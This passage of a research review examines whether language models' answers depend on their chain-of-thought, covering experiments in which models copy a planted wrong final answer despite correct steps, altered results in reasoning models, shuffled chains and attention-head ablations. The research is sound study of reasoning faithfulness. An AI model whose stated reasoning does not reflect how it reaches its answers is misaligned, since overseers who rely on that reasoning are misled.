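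A plainer filler, "The calculation above gives the result", raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 41% to 90%. Qwen 2.5-7B still scored only 27%, compared with 61% when the chain had its answer line. Garcia attributes the low score to the missing answer, citing the relocation test, in which a correct answer in the header restored accuracy to 93%. But accuracy was 94% with a *wrong* answer in the header and no correct answer line anywhere in the prompt. The missing line therefore can't by itself explain the low score, and the filler or the scoring is a likelier cause. In a related run without the answer line, the same model scored 32% under strict marking and 99% when Garcia ignored the sign.

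To reduce the influence of this drop, Garcia also examined 76 problems that Qwen 2.5-7B solved both with the answer line and with the filler. Corrupting the last part lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points with the filler. The difference is still large, but selecting problems by their results makes it weaker evidence than a comparison on the full set.

Even fillers that look harmless differ in how they affect accuracy. On 500 problems, three of them gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%, compared with 95% for the complete chain. The 14-point spread is more than twice the largest gap in the position test by Wang and colleagues. Padding only one condition could therefore create an apparent position effect of that size. It is safer to use several fillers and put each of them in every condition.

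When a model continues a chain, filler can also make it reason for longer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text or characters lengthened the reasoning, often by more than 50%, not counting the inserted text. Paraphrasing the existing chain shortened the reasoning by about 60% for most models. Padding meant to change only a hint's distance can therefore give the model more opportunity to correct the hint.

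### A protocol for corruption studies

Garcia proposes three requirements for anyone who corrupts parts of a chain to find out which parts matter.

1. Run a question-only control, and continue only if the chain raises accuracy significantly above it.
2. Record where the chain states its final answer, and report this with the results.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

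If the chains always state the answer in the same place, Garcia recommends rerunning the whole test without the answer line. A change in the most sensitive position would suggest that the answer line caused the original sensitivity.

Qwen 2.5-3B easily passed the question-only control on Garcia's GSM8K problems, scoring 97% with the chain and 6% without it. On 60 harder synthetic problems, the same model scored 18% with the chain and 8% without it. That difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), so Garcia treats the model's results on those problems as descriptive only.

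The protocol detects the most obvious confound but doesn't measure the effect of position by itself. The beginning, middle and end of a chain contain different sentences, so corrupting each in turn varies both position and content. The protocol can complement the swapping and relocation tests but can't replace them.

Garcia used the protocol and the data from the removal test on Qwen 2.5-3B to reconsider the corruption method that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. With the answer line present, a researcher would conclude that the final steps account for almost all of the effect, since corruption elsewhere does no harm. When the line is removed, corruption lowers the score by 1.7 points at the start, 6.3 in the middle and 4.0 at the end, so no position dominates.

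This rerun follows the general method but is not an exact replication. Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters, did not include GSM8K problems, and let the model write the rest of the chain after a mistake, whereas Garcia supplied the whole chain. The rerun also does not test their main finding, that reliance on the chain varies widely between tasks.

They also recognised part of the problem in a separate experiment on whether exact phrasing matters. They paraphrased only the opening of each chain and had the model write the rest because, they explained, the final steps almost always state the answer, so paraphrasing the whole chain would trivially produce the same one. On algebra word problems, they found that answers from shortened chains rarely matched the original answer until the last two steps. The rerun shows why researchers need to repeat such a test without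 the answer line before attributing the result to late reasoning.

### When the chain doesn't stop

In fixed-chain tests on reasoning models, the experimenter usually inserts the marker that ends the thinking section and expects the model to answer. But Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning after this marker and later produce a second one. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and science problems, using two methods that stop a chain early once the model's answer looks settled. Averaged over the problem sets, the share of trials with a second marker ranged from 1.3% for Qwen3-14B to 33.9% for QwQ-32B.

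The text before the second marker resembles ordinary reasoning, which suggests that in such a trial the model has continued a chain that was supposed to be fixed. For a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult competition problems, one of the stopping methods left a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it. The earlier stretch contained a median of 22 instances of "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, and the later stretch contained none.

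This can also produce a false position effect. In a detailed check on the 14-billion-parameter model, Koh and colleagues found no second marker when the model had ended its own reasoning. When they inserted the marker themselves, the rate of second markers was low if they had removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, and about 40% if they had removed more than nine tenths. An experiment that cuts chains at different points would therefore allow more hidden reasoning after early cuts than after late ones. This problem probably affects a hint at the end of a complete chain less, but the experimenter still inserts the marker instead of letting the model generate it.

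The extra reasoning can affect the answer. Koh and colleagues changed the 14-billion-parameter model's internal computation, but not the text, so that it attended more to the inserted marker. In 99 mathematics trials where the model had originally produced a second marker, it did so again in only 19%, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Experimenters can check their models' outputs for a second marker and report how often it appears for each hint position. They can also measure the probability of each answer option immediately after the inserted marker, before the model writes more.

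## Do models follow a wrong last line after correct reasoning?

In Garcia's position tests, a wrong answer line had the most influence at the end of the chain. To study this further, Garcia kept the line at the end and made it contradict the steps above it. Suppose a shop buys 4 boxes of 9 pens and sells 12 pens. The steps are 4 × 9 = 36 and 36 − 12 = 24, so 24 pens remain. The pen problem is invented, but the three conditions are Garcia's, and the accuracies are for Qwen 2.5-3B on 500 GSM8K problems.

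| Condition | What the model sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full correct chain | Question, both steps, "The answer is 24" | 97% |
| Wrong answer line | Question, both steps, "The answer is 26" | 28% |
| Question only | Question | 6% |

With the wrong last line, the model gave that line's number in 63% of trials. Another 9% or so of its answers matched neither the line nor the correct result. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from following the line rather than from other errors caused by the contradiction in the chain.

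The 97% doesn't prove that the model can use the steps, because a model that copied every last line would score 100% in that condition. The model might follow the wrong line only because it can't finish the sum. Garcia tested this on 200 problems by leaving out the answer line, and the model reached the correct answer 58% of the time, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a strongly worded wrong line, the model followed it in 87% of trials.

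The model could finish the sum without a last line on 58% of the problems, and it gave the wrong number on 87% when a last line supplied one. If both conditions used the same 200 problems, as the design implies, at least 45% of the problems belong to both groups. That would be at least three quarters of the problems the model could finish. On the 42% it couldn't finish, following the line may have been the best guess available, so calling that ignoring correct reasoning would be misleading.

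The true overlap may be larger. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96% without an answer line in the removal test, far above the 58% here, so the prompt or the choice of problems probably affects how often it finishes the sum. It is also unclear whether stronger wording caused the rise from 63% to 87%, because Garcia says in one passage that the 500-problem test used the plain line and in a table note that it used the strongly worded format.

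### How much do correct steps help?

In a second experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately, giving Qwen 2.5-3B 300 problems in each of the four combinations. These are the model's accuracies.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line, and puts the effect of the reasoning at 1 to 5 percentage points across this model and Qwen3-8B, which shows the same ordering. That is true only in the left-hand column. When the line is correct, replacing wrong steps with correct ones adds 5 points. When the line is wrong, the same replacement adds 38. The difference between the two effects is

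$$(0.40-0.02)-(1.00-0.95)=0.33.$$

When the last line is correct (left-hand column), the model scores 95% even with wrong steps, so better steps can add at most 5 points. Their influence can show when the last line is wrong, because the steps are then the only part of the chain that supports the correct answer.

The hint-following rates also show that correct steps protect the model from a wrong answer line in a substantial share of trials. After corrupted steps, the model gave the line's answer in 95% of trials, whether the line was right or wrong. After correct steps, it followed a wrong line in 56%. Garcia predicted that the two wrong-line conditions would have about the same accuracy if the answer line dominated, but they differ by 38 points. The line still has the larger effect, since correcting it raises accuracy by 60 points after correct steps and by 93 after corrupted ones.

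Some of that protection may come from copying a number rather than following the argument. In the pen problem, the last correct step is 36 − 12 = 24, so the right answer appears just before the line that contradicts it, and the model could copy 24 without checking the steps that led to it. Garcia's corruption swaps operators and raises numbers by one, which usually removes the right answer along with the sound reasoning. A version that kept the early steps but left the last calculation unfinished would help separate copying from following the argument.

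### Wrong lines in other kinds of chain

The chains so far were about arithmetic, were not written by the model, and originally ended with an answer line. Garcia repeated the test with Qwen 2.5-3B on three sets of chains that each differ in one of these ways. The chains in the first row below had no answer line until Garcia added one.

| Chains | Problems | Question only | No answer line | Correct line | Followed a wrong line |
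|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic word problems | 60 | 8% | 17% | 57% | 62% |
| The model's own chains | 147 | 12% | not tested | 88% | 69% |
| Commonsense questions | 150 | 9% | 35% | 82% | 76% |

The test on synthetic problems reversed the removal test by adding an answer line instead of removing one. In these problems, the early steps define the quantities and the later steps combine them, but no step restates the result. Adding a correct answer line raised accuracy by 40 points. Adding a wrong one reduced accuracy to zero, and the model gave that wrong answer on 62% of problems. Garcia concludes that an answer line is both necessary and sufficient for the effect.

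That is too strong in one respect, because the model ignored even a *correct* last line on 43% of the problems. If it had only copied the last line, it would have scored 100% on them. The model followed true and false lines about equally often, which suggests that it did little to check them against the steps. However, it could seldom get the answer from these chains anyway, so there was little successful reasoning for the wrong line to override. With 60 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 62% is also wide, from about 49% to 74%.

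The model's own chains give much better evidence of an override. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 300 problems and kept the 147 it got right. Garcia then showed the model its own steps with a wrong answer line at the end, and it followed that line in 69% of trials (95% interval 61% to 76%). The model had already reached the correct answer through those steps, so inability to do the problem is a poor explanation. Unfamiliar writing is also a poor explanation, at least for the steps, although Garcia supplied the wrong line.

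The model also hadn't settled on its answers before it wrote the steps. Garcia interrupted it partway through its reasoning on 200 problems and asked for an immediate answer. It was right 2% of the time after the first step and 56% with the complete chain. The steps evidently helped it find answers, though a single contradictory line could later override them.

The commonsense questions have answers in words, such as "grateful" or "the fire grows", so a habit of copying the last number can't explain the results. Garcia notes that the model followed wrong lines more often here than on arithmetic, and takes this as a sign that the effect is at least as strong. But when Garcia deleted the last step, accuracy was only 35%. Since the model followed the wrong line on 76% of the questions, the two groups must overlap on at least 11%, where the model abandoned an answer it could have reached. The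 real share may be much higher, but the high rate could also mean that the earlier steps in these chains give the model less reason to reject the wrong line.

### Altered results in reasoning models

In Garcia's experiments, the model reads a finished chain and answers. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models would correct a wrong result if they could think again. The researchers took correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the results at the ends of its calculations, leaving the steps intact. They then showed each model the question with the altered reasoning, presented as the model's own earlier thinking. They tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Doubao. They counted a model's response to an altered version only if the model had solved the problem unaided.

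In one problem, ducks lay 8,488,302 eggs a day, and their owner uses 2,456,430 of them and sells the rest for $7 each. The correct income is $42,223,104, but the altered reasoning gave $42,225,104. Kimi k1.5 correctly calculated that 6,031,872 eggs were left and split the multiplication into partial products of 42,000,000 and 223,104. It then wrote that these add up to 42,225,104, the wrong figure from the altered reasoning, although the prompt had warned that the earlier reasoning might contain errors.

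Cui and colleagues score each response on a scale where 0.5 means the model fully resisted the altered result and 1 means it fully adopted it. These are the averages for six word problems, each with one altered digit.

| Model | No warning | Told that the earlier reasoning has errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
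| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The scale makes resistance look weaker than it was. The 0.50 for o3-mini means it never adopted the wrong digit, and the 0.67 for o1 means it did so on about a third of the problems. The samples are also tiny. DeepSeek-R1 gave no final answer on three of the six problems, so its maximum susceptibility score comes from the other three. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote all the original reasoning, so it was the only model reading its own work, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

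The same thing happened in long additions and multiplications, where Cui and colleagues changed one to six digits. Without a warning, all five models adopted wrong digits to a noticeable extent, DeepSeek-R1 most of all. The models generally resisted better when more digits were changed. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may depend on the size of the error, since a result that is far off is easier to spot.

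They also found that models reasoned for less time after seeing the altered chain, in some cases by more than 60%. On the three word problems where they compared times, DeepSeek-R1 spent less time than on its first attempt, while o3-mini, which resisted better, spent more. The models that adopted the wrong result may have checked it only superficially, which would help explain why they didn't correct it, but three problems are too few to establish this.

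A model can also change its conclusion after its thinking section, while it explains its answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a changed conclusion to the end of the thinking section and comparing immediate answers with answers given after a free-form explanation. On 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, R1-Qwen-7B matched an unsupported conclusion 76.8% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 23.1% when it could explain first. On 88 factual questions from MMLU, the rates were 98.3% and 85.6%.

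The explanation made a large difference on the harder questions and a modest one on recall questions. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar drop on mathematics problems when they let a small model keep reasoning after a hint. Xiong and colleagues measured how often models agreed with the inserted conclusion, not how often they answered correctly. Other models had written the chains in these trials, so some of the reasoning may already have been wrong. Their results therefore show how readily a model abandons a stated conclusion, which differs slightly from how often it follows a wrong last line after correct reasoning. QwQ-32B, the most resistant of their six models on these questions, seldom followed the bare conclusion either way.

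### Altered results compared with altered structure

Cui and colleagues also changed the structure of the reasoning, using additions with wrong results. In one version they deleted the passages where DeepSeek-R1 reflects on its work, in another they deleted those where it verifies the result, and in a third they inserted irrelevant text about calculating angles. All three changes made the models more resistant to the wrong result, and deleting the reflection helped most. They conclude that altering the results at the end affects reasoning more than altering its structure.

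The experiment doesn't fully support that comparison, because no condition kept the correct result and changed only the structure. The baseline had the wrong result with the structure intact, and every structural version also contained the wrong result. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much damage structural changes do by themselves. It does show that disrupting the structure of a chain doesn't make a wrong result in it more persuasive.

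The deletions may have helped by removing passages that reflect on or verify the sum, since these repeat the wrong number and present it as correct. In the sample chain that Cui and colleagues provide, the altered sum appears repeatedly as the model regroups the digits, tries another method and concludes that the results match. Because the alteration is not confined to the last line, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the end of the chain.

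Cui and colleagues say their finding partly conflicts with that of Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025), who reported that structure matters more than the accuracy of individual results. But Li and colleagues studied what models learn from training on long chains. Training on examples that contain wrong numbers could teach a model to check its work, and the model could still rely on a wrong number in its own earlier reasoning.

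### Is following the line a failure of reasoning?

A model that sees a worked solution ending in "The answer is 26" and then has to give the final answer could take its task to be reporting the stated result, like someone copying the total from the bottom of an invoice. If the total is wrong, that person hasn't failed at arithmetic. On this view, Garcia's experiments measure whether the model follows a format, and reveal little about whether it can reason or would do so if asked.

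One of Garcia's replies is that the model scores 58% without an answer line but follows a wrong one 87% of the time. This rules out inability as the main explanation, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an obedient model that could do the sum would behave the same way. The commonsense results don't answer it either. They show that the model follows wrong lines even when the answers are words, but an obedient model would also do this.

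The base-model test is more informative. A base model is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Garcia gave the base version of Qwen 2.5-7B 100 GSM8K problems, and it scored 99% with a correct answer line and 0% from the question alone. With a wrong line, it answered 9% correctly and followed the line on 90%. The instruction-tuned version followed the wrong line on 59% of the same problems. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the source of the behaviour, and it seems to have reduced it here. The 31-point gap is well outside what chance would produce with 100 problems, but it comes from a single pair of models.

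This weakens the idea that models learn to obey answer lines when developers train them to be helpful. It is much weaker evidence against the broader idea that they are completing a format. In ordinary documents, text that follows "The answer is 26" at the end of a solution usually treats 26 as the answer too, and a base model has learned to predict such text. Copying the line is therefore a good prediction even when the arithmetic above it is wrong. Garcia accepts that format completion could explain the results, as could a tendency to give the most recent answer more weight.

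Xiong and colleagues provide some further evidence that models respond to format. When R1-Qwen-7B had to answer immediately, its answer matched a bare conclusion 76.8% of the time but a conclusion with supporting reasons only 39.1% of the time. If the model were responding to the argument, the reasons should have raised the match rate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two endings also differ in length and wording, and some of the larger models showed the opposite preference.

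Copying can't fully explain why models follow a wrong last line, however, because correct steps cut the rate at which Qwen 2.5-3B did so from 95% to 56%. Cui and colleagues warned models that the earlier reasoning contained errors and told them to ignore it, but Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still adopted the wrong result on the word problems, which counts against the idea that they were simply following instructions.

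A more direct test would keep the steps and the wrong line the same but ask the model to check the solution instead of giving the final answer. If it then found the error, its earlier answer would seem to come from a reasonable reading of the request. Garcia suggests instead removing the phrase "The answer is" and keeping the wrong answer in the last step. If the model stopped following the wrong answer, the phrase would be responsible for much of the effect.

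## What does the model pick up from the end of the reasoning?

Liu ran a test much like the one Garcia suggests, in a series of experiments on three small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B (Qwen, Llama and Gemma for short). Liu concludes that these models get their answer mostly by copying the last number in the chain that looks like an answer.

For the first 500 test problems of GSM8K, Liu prefills a worked solution, either intact or altered, followed by four hash signs. This answer delimiter marks the end of the reasoning, so the model writes its answer next. Most of the tests use only problems that the model had already solved with its own reasoning, which leaves 335 for Qwen, 228 for Llama and 331 for Gemma. It isn't clear who wrote the prefilled solutions, because Liu describes them as human-written in one appendix and as the model's own in another.

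### The last number in freely written chains

Liu also let the models write their own reasoning and answers on all 500 problems, with nothing inserted.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the last number in the chain | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| The same, among wrong answers only | 94.5% | 95.7% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy when the last number is correct | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
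| Accuracy when the last number is not correct | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The second row isn't the strong evidence of copying that Liu takes it to be, because a model that computes its answers can also make errors that match the last number in the chain. Liu argues that such a model's errors would match other numbers in the chain too. But suppose a model working on the pen problem writes 4 × 9 = 32, then 32 − 12 = 20, and answers 20. Its wrong answer matches the last number because it made a mistake in the multiplication and then reported the result it reached.

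There is some evidence that small models go wrong in this way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when Qwen3-1.7B gave a wrong answer on GSM8K, its reasoning steps had often contributed to the error, especially calculations and passages where the model dealt with uncertainty. Garcia's interrupted chains also suggested that models seldom settle on an answer before they write the steps. The last number may therefore be a real product of the chain, and both copying and ordinary calculation would make the answer match it. To tell the two apart, Liu had to change the number and see whether the answer changed with it.

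### Changing the last number

Qwen's accuracy was 7.9% when Liu altered every number in the chain, including the correct answer, and 100% when Liu altered every number except the correct answer. Accuracy with an intact chain was also 100%, so this comparison could not show any benefit from correct intermediate results. Liu repeated it with the base version of Qwen, which scored 73.5% with altered steps and the correct answer, and so had room to improve. Correct steps raised its accuracy by only 2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 6).

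These chains all contained the correct answer, so the model did not need the steps. The next experiment kept the steps before the answer correct and either replaced the answer with a wrong one or removed it. The accuracies are shown below.

| What the model sees after the question | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong last number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
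| Correct steps, cut before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same cut, plus a closing sentence | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

In the second row, Liu replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong number. The pen solution would read 4 × 9 = 36, then 36 − 12 = 26, and conclude with 26. In the third row, Liu cut the chain just before the sentence where the correct answer first appears, so the pen solution would stop at 36. The cut chains kept about 79% of the original text on average.

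Qwen could finish the calculation from the cut chain on 39.9% of the problems. When the same steps ended in a wrong number, it was correct on only 7.6%, slightly less often than with no chain, and it gave that number in 92.4% of trials. The last number therefore hides a calculation that the model can partly do. Accuracy with the cut chain stayed high when Liu added the sentence "The answer is determined by the steps above," so a missing conclusion can't explain the better score. Liu leaves open whether the wrong number suppresses the calculation or the model never starts it.

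The masked calculation is usually short. Liu counted a problem as one step away if a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the answer. Qwen solved 45.1% of the 237 problems in that group and 22.5% of the other 71, so about 87% of its correct answers came from problems with one operation left. Overlooking a single subtraction is a smaller failure than ignoring a long argument, but it is harder to explain by a lack of ability.

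The models might have done better on these chains if Liu had not removed the correct answer. In a separate test, Liu left the whole correct solution in place and added one sentence naming a wrong number. Liu had decided in advance that a copying rate above 70% would rule out a strong preference for the correct answer. When the wrong number differed from the correct one by 1, Qwen gave it in 94.9% of trials and Llama in 94.7%. With a random number of the same length, the rates were 88.1% and 87.2%. The models usually copied the wrong number even though the correct answer was only a sentence further back, as slot copying describes. The hash signs don't seem to be responsible, since copying stayed above 90% with three delimiters that Liu invented.

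These figures all describe immediate answers. Liu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model Zhou and colleagues used, and it copied the added number in 70.6% of trials, close to the rate they found for immediate answers. The phrase they used to force answers probably didn't distort them much. When the model also answered a shortened chain without the phrase, its answers with and without it were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. But Zhou and colleagues' hint lost nearly all its effect when the model kept reasoning, and Liu didn't test whether the added number would also lose its effect.

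### Changing the words around the number

The added sentences presented the wrong number as the answer. Liu then varied the wording but kept the same number in the same place. These are the shares of trials in which the model gave the wrong number.

| Text at the end of the chain | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
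| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

Copying falls by 69 points for Qwen and 54 for Llama between the first wording and the last, although the number appears equally late in both wordings. Recency alone can't explain a difference that large. The second wording doesn't include the phrase "the answer is", so the models aren't just responding to a familiar template. But it also describes the previous answer as mistaken, so some of its effect may come from presenting the number as a correction.

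A number at the end of the reasoning still seems to have some influence when no phrase presents it as the answer. When a note that made no claim about the answer directly followed a correct solution, Qwen copied the note's number in a fifth of trials and Llama in a third. Without a wrong number at the end, Llama made errors only about 1% of the time.

Whether a model copies the added number also depends on which number it is. When it was a subtotal from earlier in the chain, such as 36 in the pen problem, Qwen copied it 86% of the time but Llama only 25%. Llama gave the correct answer in 74.5% of those trials, although it readily copied new numbers. Even a number in the answer slot therefore doesn't always determine Llama's answer.

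### Moving the answer step

The wording test shows that a late position isn't enough by itself. To measure how much position contributes, Liu took problems with at least five steps and moved the step containing the correct answer to five places, shuffling the other steps around it. These are the accuracies on 300 problems for Qwen and 123 for Llama.

| Position of the answer step | Qwen | Llama |
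|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 68.5% | 76.7% |
| End | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Over the first three quarters of the chain, accuracy rises by 7 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. It then jumps by 31 and 20 points at the final position. A smooth recency weighting would spread the gain more evenly. The slow early rise is itself uncertain, since Llama's accuracy dips at 25% and Qwen's confidence intervals at the start and at 75% overlap.

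In a five-step chain, only one step follows an answer step at the 75% position, and that step removes most of the advantage of being last. This fits slot copying better than the late-statement claim, though Llama's extra 10 points at 75% might reflect a small advantage for late answers.

But Liu's summary that the model copies "whichever number occupies the trailing position" is too broad, even for Qwen. A model that always copied the last number would fail when the answer step was in any of the first four positions, because another step would come last. Qwen was still right 61% of the time with the answer step at the very start. The wording test suggests that this is because the result of a step like 4 × 9 = 36 isn't worded as the answer. When nothing in the last position looks like an answer, the models can apparently often find one earlier in the chain or work it out.

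Liu also tested whether distance alone disrupts the readout. Models track word order with a position number for each token, and Liu multiplied these numbers by 2.5 so that every token was nominally further from the answer. Qwen made no errors on 66 problems. When Liu instead spaced the position numbers irregularly, accuracy on ordered chains fell to 35.7%, which Liu attributes to spacing unlike any in the model's training. Uniform stretching is the fairer test of distance, though it leaves the relative distances within the chain unchanged.

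### Shuffled chains

If a model mainly needs an answer in the last position, the order of the other steps should matter little. Shuffling all the steps cut Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 68.7% in one test. When Liu kept the answer step at the end and shuffled only the others, Qwen regained 99% of the lost accuracy and Llama regained 93%.

Liu measures how well models tolerate shuffling on a scale where 0% is the model's accuracy without a chain and 100% is its accuracy with the steps in order. Qwen retained 68% and Llama 83% after the steps were shuffled. Results were similar for reasoning the models had written themselves (67% and 82%), so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain them. Shuffling individual tokens, which breaks up the numbers, left Llama with only 15% on its own chains.

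Some of Qwen's drop in accuracy after shuffling has little to do with finding the answer. Its own reasoning chains are numbered lists, and in 79.6% of its errors after shuffling, it started another list item instead of answering.

Tolerance was weaker on two kinds of logic puzzle with three answer options, where guessing would score 33.3%.

| Task | Model | Steps in order | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
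| Logical deduction | Qwen | 89.5% | 39.5% |
| Logical deduction | Llama | 43.1% | 9.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Qwen | 88.7% | 58.5% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Llama | 71.9% | 35.9% |

The part of the score above chance gives the clearest comparison:

$$\frac{p_{\text{shuffled}}-1/3}{p_{\text{ordered}}-1/3}.$$

On the tracking task, Qwen keeps 45.5% of its advantage over guessing and Llama keeps 6.8%. On logical deduction, Qwen keeps about 11% by the same formula, while Llama falls below chance. Liu had predicted weaker tolerance of shuffling because these tasks have no number at the end to copy. But models can also copy answers in words, as Garcia's commonsense questions showed. A simpler explanation for the tracking task is that the order of the swaps is part of the problem, so shuffling them can change which object ends up where. Liu accepts that the tasks differ from arithmetic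 in several ways and doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

Much larger models also tolerate shuffling, at least in mathematics. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of chains written by three models, then had each model answer immediately from its own shuffled chain. The table gives accuracy before and after shuffling.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
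|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 55.9% → 46.3% | 58.1% → 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 71.2% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 61.0% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

The loss from shuffling is less than 0.5 points on the mathematics problems but ranges from 2.5 to nearly 10 points in programming, although Chen and colleagues claim it is less than 0.5 points across all models and subjects. A program depends on the order of its lines, so a shuffled draft of a program is harder to use than a shuffled calculation.

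The mathematics result is also weaker evidence about the effect of position than it might seem. The paper's sample chain gives the answer, 70, seven times, often in a line such as "Thus answer 70". After shuffling, one of these lines may well still be near the end, with several others elsewhere. Liu's short chains allow a cleaner test because Liu could control where the answer step appeared.

When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in the mathematics chains, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 18 points to 73.3%. The stated answer clearly helps this model, but it is usually right without it, whereas Qwen scored 39.9% on cut chains. The comparison is loose because a mask still shows where the answer was. Adding the false line "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared left accuracy unchanged at 91.3%. With shuffled lines, accuracy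 fell from 90.9% to 86.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't choose an answer by counting. They don't report placing the false line last, so these results don't show that the model would resist a wrong number there.

The importance of the last position makes it harder to use shuffling to measure whether reasoning matters. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, score a chain by how much reordering its steps lowers the probability of the model's original answer, and they treat a large drop as evidence that the reasoning caused the answer. Liu's results suggest another cause of the drop, since reordering can move the stated answer out of the last position, and most of the loss disappeared when Liu kept the answer step there. Scrambling only the other steps would make the score easier to interpret.

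Yu and colleagues examined how the position of a stated answer affects such scores. They inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points and left the original steps unchanged. Depending on the insertion point, scores from cutting the chain short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and those from adding mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Their own score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, which they consider stable, but its highest value was about 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes. The first result supports Garcia's advice to record where a chain states its answer, but the evidence that reordering avoids the problem is weaker.

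### Which parts of the network do the copying?

An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Liu looked for heads that attended strongly to the correct answer just before the model gave its answer, then disabled them by setting their output to zero. Disabling the top five in Llama cut accuracy from 99% to 79% on 100 new problems, while disabling five random heads did not reduce it. In 14 of the 21 failures, Llama's answer was two or three times the correct value, which Liu interprets as a failed attempt to recalculate it.

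Qwen's copying is less localised. Disabling its top five heads had no effect. Accuracy was still 85.5% with 14 of its 336 heads disabled, but dropped to 67.5% with 15 and 22.0% with 20. Either many heads do the copying, or others can take over when some are disabled.

Setting a head to zero can push a network into a state that never arises in normal use, so Liu also replaced each head's output with its average. Llama then lost at most 6.5 points, while Qwen lost 33.5 with 20 heads replaced. The finding that copying in Llama relies on a few heads therefore depends on the method.

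In a third experiment, Liu ran Qwen on a shuffled chain but replaced the outputs of 20 heads with their outputs from the ordered version. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 88.0%, closing 61% of the gap with the ordered chain. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) points out that such a transplant can show that heads carry enough information to change the output, but researchers must disable the heads to learn whether the model needs them. Liu did both for Qwen, and only 6 heads ranked in the top 20 on both tests. The experiments identify heads that affect the readout but don't establish a complete copying mechanism.

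### Gemma doesn't fit the general claim

Gemma copied the added wrong number in only 19.4% of trials when it was off by 1 and 11.7% when it was random. These rates come from 196 problems that Liu selected because Gemma gave the correct answer when shown the undisturbed chain. On the full set, it did so only 58.6% of the time, below the 80% that Liu required for inclusion in the main results. The selection may favour problems on which Gemma is hard to mislead.

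Gemma did follow a wrong number in 57.4% of trials when Liu had replaced every occurrence of the correct answer. The two tests used different problems, but the gap between their results suggests that Gemma avoids following a wrong number mainly when the correct one is still in the chain. Position also had some influence. On the selected problems, Gemma scored 94.9% with the answer step at the end and 73.5% with it at the start.

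Liu also reports two accuracies for Gemma with intact chains in the first corruption experiment, 60.4% in the main results and 99.7% in an appendix. If the lower figure is right, that experiment fails the 80% requirement too. Liu's argument that copying is about equally strong in all three models would also be weaker, because it depends on dividing Gemma's result by the intact-chain accuracy.

The evidence that Qwen and Llama copy a wrong last number is strong, but it doesn't support a general rule for small models, and Liu found much less of this copying at 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three small models, however, are 54 to 92 points more accurate when the correct answer appears somewhere in the chain.

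## Can the beginning of the reasoning matter more than the end?

An early sentence can affect the answer in two ways. The effect is direct if the model uses the sentence when it produces the answer. It is downstream if the sentence changes the reasoning that the model writes next, and that reasoning changes the answer. In the formula that Wan and colleagues use, a direct effect changes the probability of the answer given the chain, and a downstream effect changes the probability of the chain itself.

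In the pen problem, 4 boxes of 9 pens minus 12 pens leaves 24. Suppose an experimenter supplies the first step, either 4 × 9 = 36 or the mistaken 4 × 9 = 32. The model then writes a last step that gives 24 or 20. The probabilities below are invented.

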